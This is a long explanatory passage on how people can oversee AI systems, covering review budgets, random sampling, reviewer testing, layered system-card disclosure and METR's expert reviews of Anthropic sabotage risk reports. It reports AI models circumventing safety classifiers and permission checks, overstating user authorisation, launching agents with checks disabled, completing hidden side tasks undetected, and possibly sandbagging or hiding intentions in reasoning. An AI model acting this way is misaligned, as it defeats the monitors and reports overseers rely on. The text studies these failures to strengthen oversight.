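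The formula gives an even more lopsided split. With the good filter, a flagged case is 16 times as likely as an unflagged one to contain a flaw, so the best plan is to spend about 28 minutes on each flagged case and less than half a minute on each of the others. The reviewer then finds only half a percentage point more of the flaws than under the 24-minute plan, but finds only 20% of them if the filter is useless. A manager who isn't sure of the filter should choose the 24-minute plan.

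Many systems rank cases by risk alone, which leaves out how much harm an error would do and whether a reviewer could correct it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose a score that multiplies the chance that an answer is wrong by its likely impact and by how readily a reviewer could correct it, then divides by the cost of the review. They tested it on 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. When the review queue was limited to 144 answers, both rankings filled it almost entirely with wrong answers, but ranking by risk selected about 43 errors that the available evidence could directly correct, while the new score selected about 102.

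The new score never selected answers that overstated the scope of a finding, because these are hard to correct. When Park and colleagues weighted errors by severity, the new score left 67% of the total unreviewed, compared with 55% for the risk ranking. They set the severity and correctability of each type of error by hand, and no human reviewers took part. An overseer who can reject an answer doesn't need to know how to repair it, so ease of correction should count for less when the decision is whether to approve.

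The same rule applies within a single long case, such as the log of an AI agent's work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs. In the median run, the error entered 18% of the way through, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and usually no agent acted on it. Someone who reads only the last few pages of a log will probably see the consequences of a mistake but not its source. However, an AI model did the tracing. The study also covered only failures, so it can't show how often similar warning signs appear in successful runs.

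### Why some review should stay random

The errors a filter misses are hard to notice if reviewers check only the answers it flags. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, and the filter flags the 100 that the system is not confident about. If 40 of the flagged answers and 45 of the other 900 are wrong, a reviewer who checks only the flagged answers will find at most 40 of the 85 errors. Every recorded error will be one the filter flagged, so the filter will appear to have caught them all.

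Confident errors are common. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, asked eight AI models 1,000 questions that combined text and images. All eight were overconfident on average, one by 60 percentage points.

A better signal can catch some of these errors. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on financial questions. It reports that when reviewers could check 10% to 30% of the answers, choosing them with the probe caught more errors from overconfident models than choosing them by anything visible in the models' output. But a probe can also be wrong, and nobody would find out without random checks.

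Choi and colleagues recommend sorting answers into groups by confidence, checking a random sample from each group, and weighting each group's results by its size. This gives a fair estimate of overall accuracy even when the model's confidence is badly inflated. In a simulation with 200 checks of GPT-5.5's answers, the estimate was typically off by about 2.5 percentage points when larger groups received proportionally more checks, and by 4.6 when every group received the same number.

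In the example of 1,000 answers, a proportional sample would put 90% of the checks on the confident answers. That is a good way to measure the error rate but a poor way to find errors, because most checks go to answers that are probably right. An organisation that wants to do both should reserve some reviewing time for each.

The size of the random sample depends on how rare a fault the organisation wants to detect. To have a 95% chance of including at least one instance of a fault that affects a share p of cases, reviewers need to check n cases, where

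n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a fault in 1% of cases, n is 299, and for a fault in 0.1% of cases, it is 2,995. The total number of cases hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. If reviewers always recognise the fault when they see it and don't find it in 299 checks, the organisation can be fairly confident that it affects fewer than 1% of cases. Reviewers who spend six minutes a case and find 41% of flaws, as in the worked example, would need about 740 checks for the same confidence.

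A reviewer can closely check a random sample of unflagged cases and still find almost as many flaws overall. In the worked example, the reviewer spent 120 minutes skimming all 80 unflagged cases. Spending that time on a random 12 of them, at ten minutes each, would lower the share of flaws found from 68% to 67%. After 25 such batches, the organisation would have closely reviewed 300 cases that the filter had passed, enough to show whether the filter regularly misses something common.

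When a second AI model judges every answer, people still have to check some answers themselves to measure how often the judge is wrong. Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a model with a judge on text questions. Only six would need fewer human checks than plain random sampling to reach the same precision. None would on questions with images.

An AI judge's accuracy can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but about 81% of those answers were correct, so a judge that approved everything would have scored almost as well. Using Sonnet 5 would have required four times as many human checks as using no judge. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that there is still no widely adopted method for deciding how many items people should review alongside an AI judge.

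### How much review different systems need

Two AI systems with the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review, because one may better indicate when it is wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and answers below a chosen threshold would go to a clinician. The researchers used half of the cases to choose thresholds that aimed to make the system and clinicians together right at least 76% of the time, with statistical confidence. They then tested the thresholds on the other half.

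| System | Right without review | Share of cases sent to a clinician | Lowest clinician accuracy that still meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 80.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 33.9% | 85.1% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 61.9% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 76.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but a hospital using GPT-5.4 would have to review a third more cases than one using Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and in development it met the target only when every case was reviewed.

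The shares of cases sent to review are a rough guide, because a system that uses only a few confidence values can't hit the target exactly. Qwen-3.7-Plus gave more informative confidence ratings than MiniMax-M3, but its nearest usable threshold overshot the target and sent far more cases to review. The target is also low for medicine. When Chatrath and colleagues raised it to 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its cases to a clinician.

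No clinicians reviewed the cases. The calculation assumes they would be right 90% of the time, regardless of how many cases they received. In a real hospital the throughput constraint would apply, and clinicians with twice as many cases might be less accurate. The last column of the table shows how much accuracy they could lose and still meet the target. GPT-5.4 would miss the target if the clinicians' accuracy fell below about 80%, while Sonnet 5 would still meet it at 68%.

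A filter can also reject cases before a person sees them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents one for AI solutions to hard mathematical problems, since most such solutions are wrong. One component looks for possible errors in the whole solution and then in smaller and smaller parts. Another checks whether each alleged error is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. With wrongful rejections limited to 5% of valid solutions, the filter left people with 46% fewer invalid solutions to read, on average, than a filter that took repeated votes from the same model.

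The reduction was smaller, at 34%, for research-level problems. If 2% of the solutions to such problems were valid, an expert with no filter would read 50 for each valid one. Voting would lower that to about 34, and the new filter to about 23.

Nie and colleagues knew which solutions were valid, so they could set the filter to stay within the 5% limit. In a new field, reviewers would have to check a random sample of rejected solutions to estimate how many valid ones the filter was rejecting. A filter for safety reviews needs a limit on how often it clears dangerous cases, since that is its worst error.

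### Matching cases to reviewers

Once an organisation knows which cases need a person, it has to choose the person. *Learning to defer* methods use past decisions to predict whether an AI system or a human is more likely to get a case right. Many of these methods ignore workload, so they send every case to one specialist if that specialist is the best at all of them. This would quickly create a bottleneck like the one at Meta's specialist moderation teams.

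Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best assignment under workload limits has a simple form. Each case x should go to the reviewer a with the highest value of

μₐ(x) − λₐ

where μₐ(x) is the reviewer's expected accuracy on that case and λₐ is a *shadow price*, which is higher for reviewers whose time is in greater demand.

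For example, suppose 30 of 100 cases are hard, and a senior reviewer has time for only 30 cases. The senior gets 95% of hard cases and 92% of easy ones right, while a junior gets 70% of hard cases and 90% of easy ones right. Subtracting a shadow price of 10 percentage points for the senior's limited time gives the senior a score of 85 on hard cases and 82 on easy ones. The junior's time has no shadow price, so the junior's scores stay at 70 and 90. The senior therefore takes the hard cases and the junior takes the easy ones, although the senior is better at both. Together they get about 92 cases right, compared with 87 if they split the cases at random.

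An organisation usually has to estimate its reviewers' strengths from limited records. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that needs only one person's decision on each past case and lets managers change each reviewer's workload limit from day to day. The system assigns a whole batch of cases at once and takes into account that missing a fraud may cost more than a false alarm. With nine simulated fraud analysts, it reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%.

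A case that suits a reviewer in the morning may no longer suit them by late afternoon, when they are tired. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) simulated a reviewer whose accuracy improves during a short warm-up and then falls as cases accumulate. A system that accounted for accumulated workload was more accurate than earlier methods that gave the reviewer the same share of cases. The simulated reviewer doesn't recover until the next session, so the study can't show how much a break would help.

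Assigning cases poorly can waste expertise an organisation already has. *EAIR* (2026) describes 240 simulated business decisions in which AI systems stood in for human reviewers. The only reviewer that could read the governing policy caught the decisive clause in 84% of its reviews, but received 38% of the cases. A generalist received 57% and caught the clause in 35%. If the better-informed reviewer had received every case and kept the same detection rate, the overall rate would have risen from a little over half to 84%. The result supports assigning cases by independently tested expertise.

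These studies used artificial reviewers or had quick feedback on whether each decision was right. Overseers of AI may not discover a missed flaw for months, if ever, so an organisation that wants to assign cases this way first has to measure how good its reviewers are.

### Testing the reviewers

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the volume of code passing a human checkpoint doesn't show how deeply people reviewed it, which defects got through, or whether the checkpoint changed any decision. Reviewers can be tested with seeded errors, like the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test of permission requests, to measure how much they miss.

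Airports have used planted test cases for years. In *threat image projection*, software inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into images of passengers' bags, then tells the screener whether they caught the item. Many countries require it, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the European airport in the study, screeners caught 88% of the projected items.

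One objection to planting items is that reviewers learn to recognise them, and some screeners report that they do. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 projected images, and 34% of the images seemed to have a visual fault or show an unrealistic scenario. A gun might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

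This weakens the test but doesn't make it useless. Even if screeners caught every suspicious-looking image only because it looked fake, they would still have caught about 82% of the realistic ones. Looking fake probably had a smaller effect than this assumes, because the raters had an hour of instruction on what to look for and said that only 14% of the images looked artificial overall.

Another difficulty is that planting threats changes how people search. Real bombs are so rare that screeners drift towards clearing every bag, and frequent projected threats counteract this. That is a benefit, but the detection rate may fall if the airport stops planting them.

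Organisations that oversee AI can make seeded errors harder to recognise by reusing real mistakes from past cases and varying where they appear. They should also include correct material in the same style, as Park and colleagues did, so that reviewers can't succeed by rejecting anything that looks unusual. They need a reliable way to remove the seeded errors before anyone acts on them. They also need enough seeded errors to measure a reviewer's detection rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 40 out of 50, the measured rate is 80%, give or take about 11 percentage points.

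Seeded errors test only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. A *blind second review* uses real cases. Another reviewer checks some of the same cases without seeing the first reviewer's verdict, and the overlap gives an estimate of what both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 flaws, the second finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The first reviewer found 18 of the second's 24, or 75%. If the first reviewer also found about 75% of all the flaws, those 30 suggest a total of about 40. Together the reviewers found 36, so about four remain. But more will remain if both reviewers tend to miss the same flaws.

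Organisations can run either test with different time limits to measure how much extra time helps. If reviewers find 40% of seeded errors in five minutes and 60% in ten, the second five minutes added half as much as the first. If the gain keeps halving with each extra five minutes, reviewers will find 70% in 15 minutes and never more than 80%. The organisation should assign the time limits at random, because reviewers who set their own pace spend longer on difficult cases, which could make extra time look useless or even harmful.

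## How can one disclosure serve readers with different budgets?

Even when a case reaches the right reviewer, the file may be far too long to read in the time they have. *Layered disclosure* presents the same information at several levels of detail, from a short summary down to the underlying evidence, so each reader can stop when their time runs out.

In the earlier search model, the short report was better for a reader with ten minutes and the long one for a reader with two hours. A developer that publishes both can serve both readers, but only if the short version fairly summarizes the long one and readers can move easily between them.

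### One safety claim at three depths

A claim about Claude Mythos 5.1 shows what each layer could contain. In the model's September 2026 system card, Anthropic reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it launched other agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual outputs from the model).

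| Reader's time | What the layer contains | What the reader can decide |
|---|---|---|
| One minute (about 240 words) | The claim, the worst case, the change since the last model, and the fact most likely to overturn the verdict | Whether to read on |
| Thirty minutes (seven or eight pages) | How many completions the monitor read and flagged, its detection rate on seeded errors, some typical cases and the worst one in full | Whether the evidence supports the claim |
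| Several days | The monitor itself, its instructions, the flagged records and a way to repeat the count | Whether the evidence is right |

Each sentence in the top layer should link to the passage that supports it in the middle layer, and each number in that passage should link to the records it is based on.

Suppose the monitor read 50 million completions and caught 4,000 workarounds, a rate of 0.008%. Readers of the middle layer learn that the monitor caught only 40% of seeded workarounds. If real ones are equally hard to catch, the model produced about 10,000, a rate of 0.02%. The statement "monitoring caught workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of completions" is still true, but a hurried reader may take it as the rate at which the model misbehaves.

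The claim about the monitor's detection rate is a *load-bearing claim*, meaning that the conclusion would change if it were false. The one-minute layer should state such claims, because a reader with one minute has no time to find them and a reader with several days should test them first. Someone who spent 24 hours reading random completions, at two minutes each, would read 720. If 0.02% of completions contained a workaround, they would need to read about 15,000 for a 95% chance of seeing one. Planting new workarounds and counting how many the monitor catches would be a much better use of the time.

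### Two tiers for the public

The UK government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to describe the algorithmic tools they use, has had two tiers since 2021. Tier 1 is a short, plain description of what a tool does and why, with a contact address. Tier 2 covers who is responsible for the tool, how it affects decisions, its data and technical design, and its risks. The Food Standards Agency published a record for a tool that predicts food hygiene ratings so that councils can inspect the riskiest businesses first. A café owner can learn this from Tier 1 without reading the technical details in Tier 2, which a statistician can use to examine how the tool makes its predictions.

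The two tiers came from research with the public. The government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation commissioned the research firm BritainThinks to consult 36 members of the public, who each spent more than five hours on the subject over three weeks and discussed algorithms in policing, parking and recruitment. The resulting report, *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, found that participants wanted all the information to be available but only a simple version up front. They saw the detail as mainly for experts and others who would scrutinise it.

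The consultation recorded what people said they wanted, so it can't show whether they understand a Tier 1 record or whether experts find faults through Tier 2. Publication has also been slow. The standard became mandatory for central government departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025.

In 2004 the EU's data protection authorities endorsed privacy notices with up to three layers: a short notice, a condensed one and the full legal text. In their 2018 guidelines, they added that the first layer should cover the basic facts, whatever affects people most and whatever might surprise them. Under such a rule, an AI developer that planned to give some users weaker help without telling them would have to disclose that plan in the first layer.

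In 2009 Aleecia McDonald and colleagues tested layered privacy notices with 749 internet users, who answered questions about companies' privacy practices. People with a layered notice answered faster but less accurately than people with an ordinary policy, probably because they relied on the short page when the answer was in the full text. Splitting the information into layers made some of it less likely to reach the reader, even though all of it was still available.

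### Simple first, without hiding errors

*Progressive disclosure* is a related idea from software design, in which a program shows a simple version first and reveals more when the user asks or needs it. In 2019, Aaron Springer and Steve Whittaker tested how people reacted to transparency in a system that estimated the emotion in users' writing. One version also showed how individual words affected the estimate as users typed. People expected this version to be more accurate, but changed their minds after using it. Some found the constant feedback distracting, and it exposed mistakes that clashed with their simple idea of how the system worked.

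In follow-up work, Springer and Whittaker found that people were more likely to consult the extra information while they were still learning how the system operated. They suggested starting with simplified feedback that hides possible errors, so users can form a working idea of the system.

Starting with a simple account makes sense for an overseer, but the other half of that advice does not, because an overseer's job is to find the errors that the simplified feedback would hide. The studies mostly measured how people perceived the system and its accuracy, and people can be happier with a system because they have noticed fewer of its mistakes.

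### When a flag draws attention away

A summary also changes how people read the rest of a document. In 2018 Louis-Philippe Sirois, Jean Bédard and Palash Bera used eye-tracking to study how people read a company's accounts when the auditor's report flags key audit matters. Participants who saw these matters flagged went to the related parts of the financial statements sooner and gave them relatively more attention. When the report listed several matters, participants paid less attention to the rest of the statements.

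Directing readers' attention this way helps them if the auditor has flagged the right things, just as risk-based routing depends on a good filter. An AI developer that lists its model's five main risks also implies that readers needn't look elsewhere. The experiment measured where people looked, so it doesn't show whether they made worse decisions as a result.

A developer could reduce the danger by adding one randomly chosen section to the recommended reading and labelling it as random. If each reader received a different one, a thousand readers would together cover the whole document many times over.

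### What system cards put first

Anthropic's recent cards already have some of these layers. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 opens with a four-page executive summary, which takes 16 minutes to read at four minutes a page. It covers dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, safeguards, agents, alignment, model welfare and general capabilities. In it, Anthropic judges that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low", and explains that recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty. The summary also links to a fuller risk report from August.

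A reader gets the verdict, the change, the reason and the evidence in two sentences, which is close to an ideal top layer. But the verdict is on the first page of the summary, and much of the evidence that might make a reader doubt it is on the next two. Those pages include the workarounds and the finding that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Someone who reads only the first page will miss this reason to question the rating.

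The April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic released only to selected partners, shows how a qualification can get lost between layers. The card's short abstract gives no overall risk rating. On page 14, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models" and refers readers to a separate alignment risk update. Three days after publication, Anthropic corrected that update to say that its *red-teaming* (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. A reader of page 14 would have no reason to notice the correction. When a developer corrects a claim that its conclusions depend on, it should add a note to every layer above the corrected one.

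flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post, objects that only seven of the Mythos Preview card's 244 pages cover the cybersecurity abilities that led Anthropic to restrict the model. The page count is weak evidence of a fault, because seven pages take 28 minutes to read at four minutes a page, which is about right for a middle layer. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, skipped those pages because he thought a system card was the wrong place to learn exactly what the model could do in cybersecurity.

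The post makes a better point about where the numbers appeared. News reports repeated the claim in Anthropic's launch announcements that the model had found "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities. The card's cybersecurity section gave no such count, so readers couldn't check the figure there. flyingpenguin also cites a report by the technology site Tom's Hardware that the figure relied on just 198 manual reviews. The estimate could still be right, but the number of reviews should have appeared in the same sentence.

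In another of the post's examples, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 groups of crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which an earlier model had found, and let it try five times to exploit each group. It fully succeeded in 72.4% of the 250 attempts. But nearly all the successes relied on the same two bugs, and without those bugs the rate fell to 4.4%. The card gives both figures on neighbouring pages. A summary that gave only one would either exaggerate how widely the model's skill applied or hide how reliably it exploited those two bugs, so summaries should always include both.

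### Reporting only what changed

A card can save regular readers time by highlighting what is new. The opening lines of Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 compare the model with Fable 5 and report no new concerning alignment properties. Mowshowitz approves of reporting risk as a change from the previous assessment, since new models now arrive every couple of months. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), his review of a later card, he concentrates on what is new and puts the card's section numbers in his headings so readers can easily find the original passage.

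Small changes can add up to a large one, though. If each of five new models were 10% riskier than the last, no single report would look alarming, but the fifth model would be 61% riskier than the starting point. A summary of changes should therefore include a comparison with a fixed baseline, such as the model of a year earlier.

Summaries by outsiders save other readers even more time. *How scary is Claude Mythos?* takes 21 minutes and condenses 303 pages, which would take about 20 hours to read at four minutes a page. But an outsider's summary may not independently check the developer's claims. *Against credulous AI hype* criticises a write-up of Mythos by Rob Wiblin as almost entirely an uncritical restatement of Anthropic's claims. A short, accurate restatement helps readers who want to know what a developer claims, but it gives them no further reason to believe those claims.

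### Finding the same fact in every card

Someone comparing several models needs to find the same fact in each document. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. A *model card* is usually shorter than a system card and focuses on the model itself. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage, 52 for evaluation, 38 for training and eight for licences.

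Software grouped the names by similarity, so some of the 97 names may cover different things, such as installation instructions and limits on acceptable use. Even so, a reader who searches ten cards for "intended use" will miss some of the relevant information. Mamirov and colleagues propose 20 to 30 standard fields for all high-impact models, in a format that both people and software can read.

Important information can also be hard to find within a single card. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face whose trained parameters are public. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had fields about safety, but developers often buried the safety information in a general introductory file. More popular models didn't have noticeably fuller documentation, so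 user demand doesn't seem to be fixing the problem.

Yang, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried reorganising model cards in *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture*. They collected 217 items of information from 240 AI projects and arranged them in eight modules, such as "Data" and "Performance & Limitations", each with up to five further levels of detail. Converting seven existing documents to this format shortened their prose by about 38% on average. They aimed to keep every fact, and saved words by cutting repetition and linking to fine detail.

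They measured the length of the text, so the saving in reading time is a guess. At a steady reading speed, the cut would shorten the reading time of a 1,000-word card from four minutes to about two and a half. It would shorten a 13-hour system card to about eight hours, which is still too long for someone with ten minutes, so long documents need a separate top layer as well as tighter prose.

In a pilot study with 23 practitioners, about 94% of responses favoured the new format for understanding a model quickly. Participants saw the material in a fixed order with no time limit, and nobody tested whether they understood it correctly. They also asked for more links to evidence, such as the scripts behind test results. Fifteen of the 23 preferred one of the two most detailed levels, so most still wanted detail even with a good top layer.

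The order of the items is a weakness. Yang and colleagues advise teams to start with the items that other projects report most often, and tend to show those items near the top, though they say frequency doesn't measure importance. Few projects report incidents, so a reader with one minute would probably see the licence before learning that the model had caused harm. Mamirov and colleagues give safety tests and critical risks 45% of the total weight in their scoring system. Those weights would be a better guide to what an overseer should see first.

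### AI summaries of an agent's work

An AI agent can produce far more text in an afternoon than anyone will read, so developers have begun to use AI to summarise it. In 2025 Theodore Sumers and colleagues at Anthropic described *hierarchical summarisation* for monitoring AI systems that operate computers. A model first summarises each interaction, then combines those summaries into an overview of how an account is using the system. A human reviewer starts with the overview and opens the details when something looks wrong. The overview can reveal harms that no single interaction would show, such as a click farm, where each click on an advertisement looks innocent.

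Each level of summary can omit information. Suppose an agent takes 400 steps, a model summarizes every 20 steps, and an overview condenses the 20 summaries. If each level keeps 90% of the warning signs it receives, 81% reach the reviewer, and a third level would reduce that to 73%. The reviewer can't tell from the overview which warning signs are missing.

In 2024, Yekyung Kim and colleagues asked readers of 26 recent novels to check AI summaries of them. About 90% of the best model's statements were faithful to the book, but the summaries left out important events and characters and overemphasized the endings. The same flaws would be harmful in summaries of failed agent runs, where the original error usually comes early in the log.

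AI summaries can also leave out the limits of a finding. In 2025, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI summaries of scientific texts with the originals. Some models turned specific results into broader claims in 26% to 73% of cases, and AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as human ones to contain such generalisations. Asking the models for accuracy didn't solve the problem. A safety summary with the same fault might turn "we found no sabotage in these tests" into "the model does not sabotage".

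Both studies used models that are now well out of date, and neither covered agents' logs, so their percentages don't apply directly to current monitoring tools. An organisation can test its own tool by planting warning signs at different points in real logs and counting how many appear in the top layer.

Ordinary software can count the files an agent deleted, the permission checks it disabled and the commands a safeguard blocked, then put those numbers at the top of every overview so that the AI summariser can explain these events but can't leave them out. It also helps to have a different model write the summary, since the model that did the work may overlook its own mistakes a second time.

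### Whoever writes the summary chooses what people see

The main objection to layered disclosure is that it gives the author more power over hurried readers. With layers, the seller in Persson's model could bury bad news without adding irrelevant details, by putting it in the third layer and something reassuring in the first. The seller would still have disclosed everything. The problem can also arise when a developer isn't trying to hide anything. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), a launch page aimed largely at customers, opens with the models' achievements and puts its safety section after those on performance and science. That is a normal way to present a product, but the page is the first layer many people will read.

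If every summary must fill in fixed fields for the most serious incident, the worst test result and what has changed since the last model, the author can't leave out one of these subjects because it is embarrassing. Standard fields also help readers. In a 2010 study of 764 people by Patrick Kelley and colleagues, participants found information faster and more accurately in standardised privacy tables, modelled on nutrition labels, than in full policies or layered text.

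Fields work less well for problems that nobody foresaw, and an author can fill them with vague statements. Chae and colleagues found many safety sections with a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" but no description of how anyone had tested it or when it failed. It is harder to be vague in a field that requires a number, the method used to produce it and the conditions under which the safeguard fails.

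*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving each known AI safety hazard a permanent identifier, as security researchers already do for software vulnerabilities. If a hazard in one version of a system was missing from the next summary, a reader could then check whether the developer had fixed it or had only stopped mentioning it.

Links to evidence make false statements riskier for the author. McDonald's results suggest that most readers won't follow them, but if one reader in a thousand does and finds that the evidence doesn't support the claim, that person can tell the others. Links are much less useful against omissions, because a sentence that the author left out has no link.

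To find what a summary omits, someone has to start from the full document. An independent checker could list the document's most serious findings, add a random selection of others, and ask whether any of them would surprise a reader of the summary. If the checker lists 40 serious findings and the summary prepares readers for only 25, the developer has 15 to add or justify leaving out. The checker has to read the whole document, but everyone who reads the summary benefits.

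Software can do some checks much more quickly and cheaply. It could have spotted the mismatched risk ratings in the Fable 5 card within seconds. Mamirov and colleagues used three language models to score public documentation for 50 AI models for less than $3 in total. Their system checks whether information is present and detailed, but not whether it is true. It also doesn't check whether the summary gives the information enough prominence, which people still need to judge.

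The most direct way to test a summary is to compare readers' decisions. A developer could randomly assign some reviewers to read the summary in ten minutes and others to read the full document over two days, then ask both groups whether the model is safe enough for a particular use and why. If the groups reach different verdicts, the summary should include the reasons that only the second group gave.

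## When should experts read on behalf of everyone else?

Even the most detailed public document leaves out evidence that would help attackers or competitors. Other evidence is public but takes specialists weeks to check. *Expert-mediated disclosure* responds to both problems by giving qualified reviewers deeper access than the public has and having them publish a judgement that others can use.

Having experts read on behalf of others saves the most effort when many people rely on the same claim. From August to October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours. A legislator can't spend that long on one question, but can read METR's conclusion in a few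 minutes.

The conclusion is only as good as the review behind it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10% of safety reports have a serious flaw. Reviewers examine the sections that contain a share s of these flaws, catch a share d of the flaws in those sections, and publish a share r of what they catch. If they never raise a false alarm, the chance that a report they approve has a serious flaw is

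0.1 × (1 − sdr) / (1 − 0.1 × sdr)

If the reviewers examine everything, catch 70% of flaws and publish 90% of those, their approval lowers the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to about 4%. If they examine half of the places where a flaw could be, the chance falls only to about 7%. Even if they caught every flaw in that half, it would still be nearly 6%. Readers therefore need to know what the reviewers examined and what they were free to publish, as well as how skilled they are.

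### What METR learned by asking

METR's review of an Anthropic risk report shows what reviewers can learn by asking questions. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft arguing that its model Claude Opus 4 posed very little risk of sabotage, such as secretly weakening safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), dated 28 October, agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the argument.

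The team read the full text alongside the version Anthropic planned to publish, so it could tell the public that the redactions were small, covered topics like training methods and data filtering, and seemed reasonable. Anthropic also shared an internal critique of the report, samples from its alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's capabilities.

METR then asked Anthropic to complete an *assurance checklist*, a list of assumptions that the reviewers were relying on but could not easily test themselves. The developer confirms or denies each one and briefly explains its answer. The list had ten main items, including these:

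- nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability;
- nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests;
- METR's access was good enough to bring out the model's best performance;
- there was no known reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent.

Anthropic's answers remain private. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read them, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR also got permission to interview employees who had not seen the answers. By the time it published the review, it had done only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

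The checklist's clearest success concerned the model's reasoning. Part of Anthropic's case was that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its intentions on complex tasks, so people or software reading its reasoning would probably notice a plan to cause harm. That argument is weaker if training penalised the model for writing down suspicious thoughts, because the model may have learned to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

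No one could have found this mistake by reading the draft more carefully, because Anthropic itself didn't know about it. But METR depended on the company to investigate honestly. It could not directly verify some other information it received, such as estimates of how much the computing effort behind the models had grown. METR acknowledged that its methods would not have been robust against a developer that tried to game the review.

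An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the final one listed 9 and 3. The total fell by 11, but more than 11 of the original issues were gone, because some of the final ones were new. Anthropic had resolved some of the original issues by changing the report and others by explaining something to METR in private.

### A three-week review

METR's next review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and took three weeks. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic shared its draft on 11 February 2026, METR returned a first review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent a revised report on 3 March. METR submitted its updated review for Anthropic's approval the next day.

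The published report had five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR had read all five passages and thought publishing them would add little to the public's understanding of the risk, although it thought Anthropic could release some of one passage. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions. It had the right to veto the whole review, and METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about how the model had changed since the previous version.

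METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but it was less impressed by some of the evidence. For example, Anthropic judged the model's research ability mainly from a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had first given a positive answer and changed their minds after someone followed up with them. The follow-up may have corrected misunderstandings or pressured people to give the convenient answer.

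The facts about the five employees were already in the model's public system card. METR contributed the time and expertise to compare two long documents and see why the difference mattered. Other findings required private access. Anthropic told METR that a scan of training tasks for any that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. It also said that one test of the model's ability to complete hidden tasks had methodological problems. The model had probably done worse than reported, which was slightly reassuring, but METR became more worried that other experiments had undiscovered problems.

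METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer who has to reach a verdict before release won't have that evidence.

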